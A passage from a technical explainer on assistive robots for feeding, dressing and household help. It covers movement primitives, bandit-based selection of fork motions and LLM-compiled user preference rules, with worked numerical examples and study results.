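Here y* is the requested height, φ is the list of basis-function values at the moment of the bite, and φᵀ is the same list written as a row. The product φᵀμ is the average height at that moment, and φᵀΣφ is the variance of the height, the square of its standard deviation. The number σ is the standard deviation allowed for the request, and K determines how far each coefficient moves.

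Suppose the demonstrations put the spoon 30 cm above the table on average at the moment of the bite, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The camera now measures the mouth at 34 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The share of the difference that the spoon makes up, called the gain, is

2² / (2² + 1²) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

and the new height is 30 + 0.8 × (34 − 30) = 33.2 cm. The variance falls from 4 to 0.8, so the standard deviation is now about 0.9 cm.

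The rest of the path moves too. If the spoon is 20 cm high halfway through the average motion, with a standard deviation of 3 cm and a correlation of 0.5 with the final height, the same formula raises the halfway point by 2.4 cm. The main attraction of a ProMP is that the demonstrations determine how the earlier part of the motion should change when the mouth is higher.

But the spoon stops 8 mm below the measured mouth. This compromise is sensible if the camera is unreliable but annoying if the person is sitting up straighter than usual. The error grows if the caregiver always stops at nearly the same height. With a standard deviation of 0.5 cm in the demonstrations, the gain drops to 0.2 and the spoon stops at 30.8 cm, more than 3 cm too low. Canal and colleagues record the feeding point as a distance from the face, which should avoid much of this problem because the target moves with the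 person.

Designers can also set σ close to zero, so that the average path passes almost exactly through the requested point. In *Adaptation and Robust Learning of Probabilistic Movement Primitives*, Gomez-Gonzalez, Neumann and colleagues (2018) don't use σ as a separate setting, and they complain that the original method came with no advice on how to choose σ.

### A mouth far outside the demonstrations

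If the same user sits in a higher chair, with the mouth at 50 cm, the calculation still runs without an error, even though this height is ten standard deviations above the average demonstration. It gives 30 + 0.8 × 20 = 46 cm and raises the halfway point by 12 cm, by extending a pattern from demonstrations that differed by only a few centimetres. The new standard deviation is 0.9 cm, the same as for a mouth at 34 cm, because y* does not appear in the formula for Σ_new. A small standard deviation therefore does not show that the motion is reliable.

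Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues tested this kind of reuse with a robot that poured coffee beans into a coffee maker. They moved the coffee maker around an area of 42 by 59.4 cm and counted a single spilled bean as a failure. After one demonstration, the robot succeeded at only one of ten test positions, the one nearest to the demonstration. After two, it succeeded at all ten, although ten successes in ten trials are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% by the rule used for the 300 bites. The researchers warn that a different pair of demonstrations would probably have led to failures elsewhere in the area, with motions that "might be dangerous to execute".

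Before the arm moves, a program can detect that the high chair puts the mouth too far from the demonstrated heights. It divides the distance between the requested and average heights by the combined standard deviation, √(4 + 1) = 2.24 cm. The result is 1.8 for a mouth at 34 cm and 8.9 for one at 50 cm. If the program rejects anything above 3, it accepts heights from about 23 to 37 cm. *Learning Skills from Demonstrations* (2022) describes a related method called via-point movement primitives. This method reshapes the motion if the requested point is probable enough under the demonstrations, and otherwise shifts the whole set of motions to the new place. Shifting preserves the shape of the motion, but it can take the spoon through places where no caregiver has moved it.

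Five demonstrations are also too few to set such a limit well. If their heights have a standard deviation of 2 cm, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.7 cm, assuming a Gaussian distribution. For a mouth at 34 cm, the spoon would still end up between 32.4 and 33.9 cm, but the cutoff could be anywhere from 5 to 17 cm from the average. Estimating the whole table Σ takes even more data. Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues found that the usual estimates became stable only after about 50 demonstrations, or about six if the calculation starts by assuming that the joints vary independently. It seems wiser for engineers to test a range of mouth heights and fix the limits in advance, as FEAST's designers did with its parameter domains.

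### What the formulas guarantee, and the limits to add

With a DMP, y is guaranteed to approach g from any starting point if k and d are positive, the push fades to zero and the goal stays still. Saveriano, Abu-Dakka and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Movement Primitives in Robotics*, list this guarantee among the reasons the method is popular. A ProMP's average path passes through the requested point if σ is zero and the demonstrations varied at that moment. The path resembles the demonstrations as long as the requested point is similar to what was demonstrated.

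Both results concern the computed path. The basic equations don't account for a cup, a wheelchair or the user's teeth, and when they describe the spoon's position, they also leave out the robot's elbow. They don't limit force either. If the user's chin is in the way, the path still leads to the goal, and how hard the spoon presses depends on the controller that drives the arm.

Software can compute a formula's whole path in advance and check every point on it, which is a big advantage over a network that chooses each motion as it goes. Wong and colleagues' design suits such a check well because it measures the mouth once and then keeps the goal fixed. For the same reason, their robot cannot respond if the person moves or closes their mouth, a limitation they acknowledge and plan to address with continuous tracking and a retreat when the mouth closes. But once the goal can move, the robot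 may leave the path that the software checked, so the checks have to continue during the motion.

A caregiver-taught motion therefore needs at least these additions:

- tested ranges for the goal and the duration
- a collision check that covers the whole arm
- a cap on force, with a rule for what happens when the arm reaches it
- a way to stop or retreat when the person moves, coughs or closes their mouth

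Engineers can enforce some of these limits with an action filter. They can also build limits into the equation. Gutierrez and colleagues describe terms that steer the motion around obstacles, and mathematical barriers that keep it inside a permitted region. But adding a term changes the equation, so someone has to prove again that the motion reaches its goal. And if the user's hand is covering their mouth, no path can reach the mouth while avoiding the hand.

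Force limits have to be set for each task. In *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Rafiq, James and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that pulls a sleeve up a person's arm and doesn't use movement primitives. They treat forces up to 15 newtons as normal, 15 to 35 as a possible snag and more than 35 as hazardous, based on 28 trials in which an occupational therapist dressed healthy volunteers who held their arms as stroke patients might. Above 35 newtons, the robot pauses and asks whether to let the user free the garment, try to free it itself or give up. If the user reports pain, it slows down, then stops if that doesn't help. These limits would be much too high for feeding, where the Washington robot stops approaching the face at 1 newton.

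The Barcelona institute's later hospital robot is much more restrictive than its 2016 design. Barrué, Suárez and colleagues (2024), in *NYAM*, tested it with nine patients, who each used it for an afternoon snack on five consecutive days. In the two versions that track the face, the robot chooses from a set of recorded paths and positions the path relative to the mouth. The researchers say they used recorded paths for safety. Caregivers can adjust the speed and waiting times, and patients generally wanted the robot to go faster. A magnet holds the spoon on but lets it come off in a collision, and the robot stops if the motors have to work too hard. The study was about regaining patients' attention, so it doesn't settle whether caregivers should teach motions. But engineers can test every path on a short list, which they can't do for paths caregivers haven't created yet.

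### Needs that a different curve cannot meet

Some of the hospital patients forgot that they were eating. The version of the robot that could prompt them had to regain their attention for 57 of 261 spoonfuls, and 39 of those prompts went to one patient. It did this mostly by speaking, and it could not have learned when to speak from any change to the spoon's path. The robot also needs other skills to cut or recognize food, since a DMP or ProMP for bringing food to the mouth can do neither.

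Touch is a harder problem, because the same path can be gentle or painful depending on where the person's tongue or arm is. In dressing, for example, the robot has to react to cloth that catches and to an arm that moves inside the sleeve. According to *Dressing in Motion* (2026), most earlier dressing methods assume that the arm stays still. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) drops that assumption. Its policy dressed 12 participants in two long-sleeved garments over 264 trials while they moved their arms in various ways, and it did much better than earlier methods. In reviewing recent work on moving arms, *Dressing in Motion* describes a policy that researchers trained in simulation and then fine-tuned with real-world force measurements. That robot learned to respond to touch through changes to its network weights, a step that a stored motion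 formula is meant to avoid.

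## Learning which of a few fork motions to use

A robot can learn which motion to use without changing any of the motions its engineers tested. *Tractably Adaptable Food Manipulation for Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Gordon, 2023) applied this idea to unfamiliar food on the Washington feeding robot.

No laboratory can test every food in advance, because a typical grocery store stocks about 40,000 products, and two banana slices that look alike may need different handling if one is riper. The robot therefore has to learn during meals, and it will drop food while it learns. In one study, ten people with limited movement said they would accept failed pick-ups about 30% of the time on average. After adding the answers of eight people who watched videos, Gordon set a target of 80% success.

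### One attempt, step by step

The first version of the system has six motions. The fork can hit the food at three angles:

- with the handle upright, pressing with up to 25 newtons
- with the tines upright, which concentrates the pressure on hard food, up to 20 newtons
- tilted the other way, which stops soft slices from slipping off, up to 10 newtons

At each angle, the fork can line up with the food's long side or turn across it. Each attempt then goes as follows:

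1. The camera photographs the piece of food, and a neural network turns the picture into a list of numbers, the *features* x.
2. A selection rule picks one motion, a.
3. The robot carries it out. The attempt is a success if the food stays on the fork for five seconds.
4. The software updates its estimate for motion a, and only for that motion.

Statisticians call this a *contextual bandit*. The features are the context, and "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine. A gambler sees what the chosen machine pays but not what the others would have paid.

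### The selection rule

The robot has to balance using the motion that looks best against trying others that may be better. Gordon's main rule is LinUCB, which Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, developed to choose news stories for visitors to Yahoo's front page. It picks

argmax_a [θ_a·x + α√(xᵀA_a⁻¹x)]

- argmax_a means "the motion a with the highest total".
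- θ_a is a list of coefficients for motion a, one per feature. It is not the θ that stands for the base policy's weights.
- θ_a·x multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds up the results, which gives the estimated chance of success.
- A_a is a table that summarizes the foods on which the robot has tried motion a. It starts with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and every try adds xxᵀ, where xᵀ is x written as a row.
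- The square root measures uncertainty. It is large if the robot has rarely tried motion a on similar food.
- α sets how much extra credit an uncertain motion gets.

After an attempt with result r (1 for success, 0 for failure), the software adds xxᵀ to A_a and rx to a running total b_a, which starts at zero. The new coefficients are θ_a = A_a⁻¹b_a.

Suppose there is only one feature, which is 1 for soft food and 0 for anything else. Then A_a is a single number, 1 plus the number of tries on soft food. With α = 0.5, the choice for a slice of banana might look like this:

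| Motion | Tries on soft food | Successes | A_a | Estimate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 8 | 5 | 9 | 5/9 = 0.56 | 0.5/√9 = 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Tilted | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.5/√4 = 0.25 | 0.75 |

The robot tilts the fork, although the upright motion has the higher estimate. If the banana falls off, the tilted motion's total drops to 0.40 + 0.22 = 0.62, and the robot goes back to the upright motion for the next slice. If the banana stays on, the total rises to 0.82 and the robot keeps tilting. Gordon used α = 0.01, but with thousands of features instead of one, so that value is not comparable to the α in this example.

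### What is frozen and what changes

The features come from a network called SPANet. *Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2019) describes its training data, 2,450 attempts to pick up 16 foods with the six motions. On foods left out of training, the success rate of SPANet's suggested motion fell by 18%, a gap that learning at the table should close.

SPANet's last layer is linear and multiplies 2,048 features by a list of coefficients for each of the six motions. Gordon froze everything before that layer and let LinUCB update the coefficients, so learning changes 6 × 2,048 = 12,288 numbers. The code for the motions also stays the same.

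This design doesn't leave the policy fixed under Huang and colleagues' rule, because the last layer is part of a neural network. For testing, though, it is much more like a settings menu than like fine-tuning, because the output is one of six motions whatever values the 12,288 numbers take. If engineers have shown that all six are safe on any food, that evidence still holds after the robot learns. The measured pick-up rate goes out of date, because it depends on which motion the robot chooses.

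The learning is also unusually easy to undo. A_a and b_a are sums, so if the robot has stored the features and result of an attempt, it can remove only that attempt by subtracting its contribution. Users couldn't make sense of the coefficients, but a screen could show them the six estimated success rates. They still can't easily predict the next motion while the robot is learning. One participant in Gordon's study liked that the robot "tried something new every time", but others may not.

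### How many dropped bites it takes

Gordon trained SPANet without apples, bananas and grapes, set its last layer to zero, and then gave the robot 20 attempts at each of the three foods. With each of three selection rules, the robot failed 10 to 15 times in 60 attempts. Gordon estimates that the robot fails at most about ten times on a new food before it settles on a good motion.

In a more realistic test, the last layer had already learned from other foods. A rule that always chose the motion with the highest estimate now did badly, probably because it kept choosing motions that had worked before. LinUCB performed most consistently. After 20 attempts at the new food, the robot still chose well for a familiar one, with no sign of the forgetting that Chen and colleagues saw in their fine-tuned network. But each run tested this with only five attempts at one familiar food.

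Gordon concedes that so many failures may be unacceptable in a single meal, but weighs them against the robot's whole life because the robot has to learn only once. This is reasonable for carrots but less so for steak, which gets firmer as it cools, so the best motion may change during the meal.

Touch can reduce the number of failures. Using data from a force sensor in the fork, a small network can classify food as hard, medium, soft or hard-skinned within the first 50 milliseconds of contact. The fork is already in the food by then, so it is too late to change the current attempt. But the classification helps the software learn from the attempt, because foods that feel alike tend to need the same motion. With eight new foods and 64 attempts, the robot failed 22 times with force data and 27.7 times without. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

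In these experiments, a person recorded whether each attempt had succeeded. At home, the robot would need to detect this itself, and it would learn the wrong motion if it mistook an empty fork for a full one.

### Foods that no motion in the set can pick up

The selection rule can only choose from the motions it has. If none of them works on a food, the robot will try them all and keep failing. Gordon tested three skewering motions like those above on 14 foods, and they never picked up jello or a leaf of spinach. Jello slid off unless the fork rotated as it lifted, and spinach needed a sideways push to wedge the fork between the leaf and the plate.

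To get a better set, Gordon, Nanavati and colleagues (2023), in *Towards General Single-Utensil Food Acquisition with Human-Informed Actions*, recorded nine people without disabilities picking up 496 bites of 13 foods. They based the foods on photographs of everything a man paralysed from the top of the neck down ate in a week. They described each usable motion with 26 numbers, such as the angle of approach and the speed of any twist inside the food. A clustering program then grouped similar motions and chose one to represent each group, giving 11 in all.

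The robot tried these 11 motions and the three skewering motions ten times each on all 14 foods, making 1,960 attempts in about 33 hours. The best of the 11 motions for each food succeeded 94.6% of the time on average. Spinach was lowest at 70%, and every other food reached at least 90%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the same ten attempts were used both to pick the best motion and to measure it. If all 11 motions really worked 80% of the time on some food, at least one would almost certainly succeed nine or ten times out of ten by luck. But luck can't explain the improvement on jello, which went from impossible to at least 90%.

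Next, the robot had to learn for itself which motions worked, using LinUCB and force data. It made one attempt at each of the 14 foods per round. About half the attempts succeeded in the first round, and the success rate reached the 80% target by the eighth. The researchers stopped after round 13, the first with more than 90% success. At least 13 of that round's 14 attempts succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 69% to 99%. The researchers estimate that, at a minute per attempt, the robot could learn two to four new foods in a 30-minute meal.

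The definition of success also affects what the robot learns. For rice and noodles, Gordon and colleagues counted anything above 200 milligrams as a success, which is about 15 grains of rice or one noodle. A robot that learns from this measure could become very reliable at serving portions too small to be a useful bite. The researchers also marked the food's position by hand, so errors by a food detector would lower the success rate further.

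Even 11 fork motions cover only one utensil, and choosing among them would not have helped with any of the problems the Washington team had with a spoon. *Study in Spoons* (Rainbolt, Sathanur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team had to build a motorized wrist with two joints to keep the spoon level, and program new scooping motions, to serve soup, cereal and yogurt. With pecans, the spoon kept going to the middle of the bowl until it had dug a pit and came up nearly empty, so the researchers had to shake the bowl or refill it.

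Gordon suggests that a caregiver could add a missing motion by guiding the arm, as in the Barcelona design. Gordon also suggests splitting each motion into its approach, its movement in the food and its lift, and letting the robot combine these parts. Eleven of each would give 11³ = 1,331 motions. The robot could then probably pick up more foods, but engineers would have far more motions to test and the robot would have far more to try.

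### Asking the user, and reading the food

A person can often see that a banana needs a gentle fork angle. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives a robot with six fork motions a seventh option, asking the user which motion to use. The robot compares a pessimistic estimate for the motion that looks best with an optimistic estimate for the runner-up. In the banana example, the upright motion could be as low as 0.56 − 0.17 = 0.39 and the tilted one as high as 0.75, a gap of 0.36. The robot asks if this gap is larger than the predicted burden of a question multiplied by a scaling factor.

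In a study with 19 people, this method had a 26% higher success rate than plain LinUCB, which worked on carrots and cantaloupe but did poorly on bananas. But only one of the 19 had a mobility limitation, and the predicted burden depends on whose answers the model learned from. In simulation, with a model trained on people without limitations, the robot asked about 87% of foods and had an average success rate of 0.67. With a model trained on people with limitations and on therapists imitating them, the robot asked about a third of foods and its success rate was 0.34, barely above the 0.29 of a robot that never asks. The simulation also assumed that the user always knows the best motion.

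*SAVOR* (2025) replaces the bandit with a model that reads images and text, and uses the six skills of FLAIR, the earlier Cornell system. Before deployment, researchers tried the skills with each utensil and recorded the results. With a plastic fork, for example, skewering nuts worked 0 times out of 5 and scooping them worked 3 times out of 5. During the meal, the model chooses a skill based on this record, the attempts so far and estimates of the food's softness, moisture and stickiness. After a failed attempt, a second network uses camera and force data to revise the estimates.

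Both networks stay frozen during the meal, and the robot stores what it learns as text and a few scores from 1 to 5. This design fits the definition of a fixed policy better than Gordon's does, and people can read what the robot has learned. Across ten dishes, the robot picked up 69 of 79 items within three tries, compared with 58 for FLAIR, which chooses motions by type of food. But a simpler version, in which the model judged the food from a single photograph after contact, picked up 64, so just over half of the improvement didn't depend on the force data or the memory of earlier attempts.

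### When a wrong choice costs more than a bite

When a robot picks up fruit with a fork, the wrong motion usually wastes a minute and perhaps squashes a slice of banana. Trial and error is acceptable here because the mistakes are minor, but mistakes in other tasks can be more serious.

Hot soup is an exception, because a scoop can fill the spoon and count as a success, then spill on the way to the mouth. Rainbolt and colleagues also found that having to keep the spoon level sometimes made the arm take odd routes, such as over the user's head. A man with quadriplegia who watched videos of these movements said he "would have kill-switched immediately". A fork through the middle of a long carrot may hold it securely but make it hard to bite off. A robot that scores only the pick-up can't learn from these problems.

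Errors are most serious when the fork approaches the mouth. Gordon proposes that a robot could also learn online how to bring food to the user. Participants in the study were only slightly stricter about errors at this stage, accepting them about 25% of the time, but those errors were staged, and the robot recovered from them by itself. LinUCB is designed to favour motions it has little data on, and ten failures per food would be intolerable if a failure meant a fork in the cheek. Near the face, engineers would have to make sure that every motion on the list was safe, so that the robot was only learning which one the user found most comfortable.

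## Preferences written down as rules the robot consults

A fork motion either holds the food or drops it, so a robot can learn from its own results which motion to use. It can't learn where someone keeps their socks this way, because socks fit equally well in a drawer or on a shelf. The owner has to tell the robot, which can store the answer as a preference note. An LLM can turn the note into fixed rules once, before the robot moves, or reread it at every request.

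### From four garments to a rule

Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*, describe a wheeled robot with one arm that picks things up off the floor and puts them away. Naming a place for every object would be tedious, so the owner gives only a few examples:

- yellow shirt: drawer
- dark purple shirt: closet
- white socks: drawer
- black shirt: closet

An LLM receives these examples, written as a short computer program, and completes the program with a one-line summary that assigns pale garments to the drawer and dark ones to the closet. This summary is the stored rule. If the robot later finds navy socks, which aren't in the examples, the LLM applies the rule and chooses the closet.

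For each object on the floor, the robot goes through the same steps:

1. A camera above the room finds the nearest object, and the robot drives to it.
2. A camera on the robot takes a close-up. An image classifier decides which category in the rule fits best, such as "dark-colored clothing".
3. The LLM uses the rule to find the place for that category. A second rule, made from examples in the same way, determines whether the robot places the object or tosses it.
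4. The robot picks up the object and carries out the chosen skill.

Wu and colleagues tested the rules on 96 written scenarios set in bedrooms, kitchens, living rooms and pantries. With a summarized rule, a GPT-3 model chose the right place for 91.2% of new objects, compared with 78.5% with only the examples. Its accuracy was 45.6% with no information about the owner and 97.5% with summaries written by a person.

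In real rooms, the robot put away 85% of 240 objects correctly. The overhead camera found 92.5% of the objects, the classifier assigned the right category to 95.5% of those, and the chosen skill worked 96.2% of the time. Once the robot had a category, the LLM always chose the right place and skill, so the errors came from finding, identifying and handling the objects.

Wu and colleagues mention that some people want their shirts hung in a closet, but the robot's placing skill drops objects from just above their destination. Even if an owner wrote a rule about hanging shirts, the robot would still drop them on the closet floor.

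### Why summarizing helped

When the LLM had only the four examples, it put black and navy socks in the drawer and white and beige shirts in the closet. This is sensible, but it contradicts the example of the yellow shirt in the drawer. Asking for a summary made the LLM look for a pattern in the examples before it placed anything. Wu and colleagues compare this to the finding that LLMs do better when they write out intermediate steps.

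The summary also made the classifier more accurate. It was right 95.5% of the time when it chose among the two to five categories in a rule, 70.7% when it chose among the names of all the objects in the scenario, and 52.3% when it chose among the object names from every scenario.

Newer LLMs seem to need the summary less. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, compared the two approaches using four more recent models, including GPT-5.2. The figures are the average percentage of choices that matched a made-up user's preferences:

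| Type of request | TidyBot-style summary | Examples with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tasks | 75.3 | 82.8 |
| Putting objects away | 35.5 | 38.1 |
| Fetching objects | 31.0 | 27.4 |

The results varied so much between models that none of these differences means much. Condensing may still help when the robot has a long history to draw on. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-5.6 Sol. The robot's average success rate rose from 67.0% to 77.4% when it could search a list of facts extracted from earlier conversations instead of reading every conversation in full, although it did slightly worse in one of the three households.

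Users can also correct a written rule. Wu and colleagues found that some summaries merely listed the example objects, and that others merged the top and bottom drawers into "drawers". A subtler error appears in a conversation that Hyk and Saisubramanian reproduce, in which a user asks to avoid caffeine after 2 pm. The LLM's rule is to avoid caffeinated drinks "after lunch", so if the user finished lunch at 12:30, the rule would wrongly exclude coffee for an hour and a half. The user could easily spot this mistake in a list of four rules.

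### From a comment to a decision tree

The University of Pittsburgh rules that Shankar and colleagues describe cover how the robot behaves around a person. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a robot fetching things in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen and setting them down near the user. They then spoke or typed comments in their own words, ranging from 4 to 226 words. The software turns these comments into rules for the robot's speed, its distance from the user and how often it announces what it is doing.

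1. **Reasoning like a therapist.** An LLM (Gemini 2.5 Flash) goes through the task one phase at a time, such as driving to the counter or picking up a plate. It combines the comments with an interview about the person's condition and equipment, and sorts the information into the categories of a standard framework for occupational therapists. For example, it files "I don't like it on my left side, it makes me feel unsafe" under values and beliefs. This stage is meant to find the reason for a request, because someone may want a slower robot on account of weak muscles or simply to feel safe.
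2. **Writing beliefs.** For each setting, the LLM writes a default and any IF/THEN exceptions, each with a BECAUSE. The rule about keeping a greater distance at the user's side, for example, has the reason that the user is uncomfortable with the robot entering their personal space.
3. **Building trees.** The LLM turns the beliefs into a tree of yes-or-no questions for each setting. Here the distance tree would ask, "Is the robot approaching the user's side?" Yes leads to high and no leads to medium.
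4. **Scoring ten candidates.** An LLM can give a different answer each time, so the software runs the whole process ten times. GPT-5.1, a model from another company, then scores the structure of every tree. Each question should be about a single observable fact and have separate yes and no branches, and every path should end in a permitted setting. A tree gets from 1 to 5 points on each of these three criteria, so a set of three trees can score up to 45.
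5. **Choosing a set.** The highest score wins, and the earliest set wins a tie. If none of the ten is flawless, the software stops and asks for human review.

The chosen trees then work without an LLM. If each of the three settings has three levels, the trees can produce only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, whatever the user said. Testing each combination with 300 clean runs would take 8,100 runs. The tests would also have to cover settings that change during a task, such as slowing down while turning towards the user, because different trees change them at different moments. The robot also has to sense the conditions in the trees correctly, because even a perfect tree gives the wrong distance if the robot misjudges which side it is on.

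### Six minutes of comments

Shankar and colleagues compared open comments with two other ways of finding out what people want. Each of the ten participants tried all three methods, in varying order.

| Method | Average time |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire: choose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Open comments | 6 min 16 s |
| Pairwise comparisons: choose the better of two robot behaviours, 153 times | stopped at 30 min, with about 41 done |

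At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. Participants found comments less burdensome than comparisons on every part of a standard workload scale.

The difference between comments and the questionnaire is smaller. Comments scored better on mental and physical demand but slightly worse on effort and frustration, which the researchers attribute to one participant who had just done the exhausting comparisons. They argue that a questionnaire scales badly because someone has to write a new one for every new robot ability. But with only three settings that is little work, and no LLM has to interpret the answers. People can use a comment to raise something the questionnaire doesn't cover, but the trees can use it only if it concerns speed, distance or announcements.

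### What the reviewers could and could not catch

Three occupational therapists rated the LLM's reasoning and the final trees on five-point scales. All three ratings fell within one point of each other for 93.3% of the items on reasoning and 90.0% of those on the trees. These percentages measure only how closely the therapists agreed, so three ratings of 2 out of 5 would count as agreement. Shankar and colleagues do report that the therapists found the trees safe and faithful to what users wanted. The therapists criticized the LLM for sometimes misusing clinical terms and for not anticipating needs from a diagnosis. They also criticized the robot because it wouldn't reduce its announcements as the user got used to it.

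Two experts also traced all 42 beliefs into the trees by hand and found no errors. By the formula used for the 300 bites, this result is compatible with an error rate of up to 6.9%.

GPT-5.1 had a much narrower job. When the researchers put structural faults into 360 sets of trees, it gave the expected score about 97% of the time. But they had instructed it to ignore clinical logic, so it didn't judge whether a tree suited the user. If a user complained about the robot approaching from their left and the first LLM wrote "side" instead of "left side", the tree would still get full marks. The robot would then also keep its distance on the right, perhaps leaving a cup beyond the reach of the user's stronger hand. FEAST made the same kind of error with its valid but unwanted change to CR1's fork and wiper, and only someone who knows what the user meant can catch it.

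The ten candidates could help here, but the system ignores differences in what they would make the robot do. If six sets specify low speed near the user and four specify medium, and all ten are flawless, the system selects the earliest. A disagreement would probably mean the comment was ambiguous, so software could instead compare the settings the ten sets produce in each phase and ask the user about any that differ.

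The study also didn't test whether people would like the resulting behaviour. Participants saw only videos of the default behaviour, in which the robot drove and spoke by itself but a person controlled its arm remotely. They later rated the rules made from their comments without trying a robot that followed them. Shankar and colleagues cite research suggesting that people react to videos of simple tasks much as they do to a real robot, and they left out feeding and handing objects over. They didn't measure how much the therapy framework contributes either, although they say translating comments directly into trees caused severe logical errors in pilot tests.

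### Compiled rules and notes read afresh

The Pittsburgh trees are *compiled*, meaning that an LLM translates the user's comments once and ordinary code then applies the result. On other robots, the notes go directly to the LLM. In *CarryOn* (2026), the planner receives the user's profile with each request. TidyBot is between the two, because its LLM applies the rule to every object but is given only the object's category. Engineers could therefore query it once for each of the two to five categories and store the answers in a table for the owner to check.

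If the user asks to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, a compiled rule might forbid the robot to bring coffee, black tea or cola after 14:00. The rule gives the same answer every time, and a tester can check it at 13:59 and 14:01. But it would allow green tea, which isn't on the list. An LLM that reads the original note probably knows that green tea contains caffeine. It might also decide that coffee at 14:10 is acceptable because the user sounds tired, and nobody can list in advance all the situations where it would make such an exception.

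*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets users decide how strictly to apply each rule. The system plans things like holidays and meals and doesn't control a robot. If the user marks a rule as hard, an LLM translates it into formal logic and then back into plain language for the user to approve. A program called a model checker then searches the plan for violations. For a soft preference, an LLM rates the plan from one to five stars. Lee and colleagues liken ordinary instructions to an LLM to soft preferences, because such instructions influence its behaviour but don't guarantee it.

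However, an LLM can make mistakes when it translates a user's requirement into a hard rule. One user required that the cook get a snack during cooking, but the LLM's rule required only a snack at some point, so getting one before cooking would have satisfied it. Four of the 36 rules that the researchers examined lost an "and" or an "or" in this way. The plan also needs translating, and an LLM once recorded dicing tomatoes as mixing. The system used GPT-4 and a small fine-tuned model, and current LLMs would probably make fewer such mistakes.

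Code can also create notes from the robot's own records. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) favours this because the same records and rule always produce the same note, while an LLM may write a different one the second time. The paper acknowledges that simple counting can't produce every useful lesson, such as that the robot should approach more slowly when the user calls a cup fragile.

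### How reliably LLMs follow notes

*Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) reports that the LLMs it tested tended to rely on common sense instead of what they had stored about the user. GPT-4o completed 95.0% of simulated household tasks when the instruction contained all the necessary details, 85.1% when it had to use one stored memory, and 63.9% when it had to combine two.

Newer models are much better at following written preferences. One part of Kim and colleagues' test gives the robot the customs of a family celebrating Korean New Year. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 87 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for GPT-4o, the model that FEAST used. The researchers then reversed some of the rules, for instance by having children served before their elders. Of the 57 cases that various models had passed under the original rules, they also passed 56 under the reversed ones. This is good evidence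 that current models follow the note they are given, even when it goes against custom.

But 87% is low for a rule that matters. If ten requests a day involve a house rule, a robot with that success rate would fail more than once a day on average. Some failures came from botched commands, but a separate judge found Fable's intended response appropriate in only 91 of the 100 episodes. A robot could reasonably rely on an LLM to remember how someone takes their coffee, but for an allergy it also needs a compiled rule that can block the wrong item.

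Changing the LLM can alter the robot's behaviour even if the notes stay the same. When Hyk and Saisubramanian gave rules written by one model to another, many of the rules still worked, but accuracy varied with the pair of models and the task. Replacing an LLM that runs while the robot is in use changes θ, so the manufacturer has to repeat its tests. Compiled trees avoid this problem because they run without the LLM that wrote them.

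Hyk and Saisubramanian also propose a safeguard for edits to the notes. Their system accepts a new version only if it does at least as well as the old one on decisions the user has already judged. When a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, the safeguard rejected 25 of 33 proposed changes. But the method assumes preferences are stable. If someone's condition worsens and they need the robot to do things differently, their earlier judgments could lead the system to reject the right change.

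### Corrections that become new code

Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, use notes to give a robot new skills. Twenty people watched a simulated arm attempt 20 tasks and interrupted it with a total of 224 corrections. Their system, MEMO, uses an LLM to rephrase each correction and file it by action and object. It also stores code from successful attempts as templates. Later it merges similar corrections and removes any that conflict with code that worked. For a new task, the LLM retrieves the relevant entries and writes new code.

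On five unfamiliar simulated tasks, MEMO succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 42% for the next best method. With the same stored entries, a real arm succeeded in 88% of 25 attempts, although people could correct it up to five times per attempt. In simulation, merging the notes raised success at pouring from a can from 40% to 100%, because the LLM no longer retrieved corrections unrelated to pouring. With only five attempts at the task, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the result suggests that a robot can perform worse as its notes accumulate.

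MEMO gives a robot abilities that no speed or distance setting could provide, without changing network weights. But because the LLM writes new code for each task, engineers can't test all of it in advance, whereas they can test all 27 combinations of settings. MEMO also pools corrections from many people. This works well for opening a door, where everyone wants the same result, but it could be harmful for personal preferences because merging might remove a note that one user depends on.

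### When the request itself is vague

Even with good notes, a robot may not know what "help me with the laundry" means. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a robot that works out what kind of help someone wants by comparing the tasks they do alone with the tasks they ask it to do. An AI model that reads images and text rates each task on 15 physical and mental demands, such as reaching overhead or lifting. A simple statistical model then uses these ratings to estimate how likely the person is to want help with a given task.

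When a vague request arrives, the AI model suggests ten tasks and scores their relevance to the situation. The system multiplies each relevance score by the estimate of whether the person wants that kind of help. A task with scores of 0.6 and 0.8 gets 0.48, so it ranks above a more relevant task with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, which gets 0.27. The robot offers the two highest-scoring tasks and the user chooses, so a wrong guess wastes time but doesn't start an unwanted movement.

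Aliasghari and Nejat tested the system on videos that ended with the same laundry request. The system most often suggested fetching a garment from the top of the dryer if the person had earlier asked for help with reaching high, and picking up a sock from the floor if they had wanted help with bending. In 29 of 30 trials, at least one of the system's two suggestions suited both the person and the job, but the suggestions took about a minute to appear. The researchers have not yet run a user study. The method may also work poorly for people with paralysis, because someone who does no physical chores alone gives the system nothing to compare with their requests.

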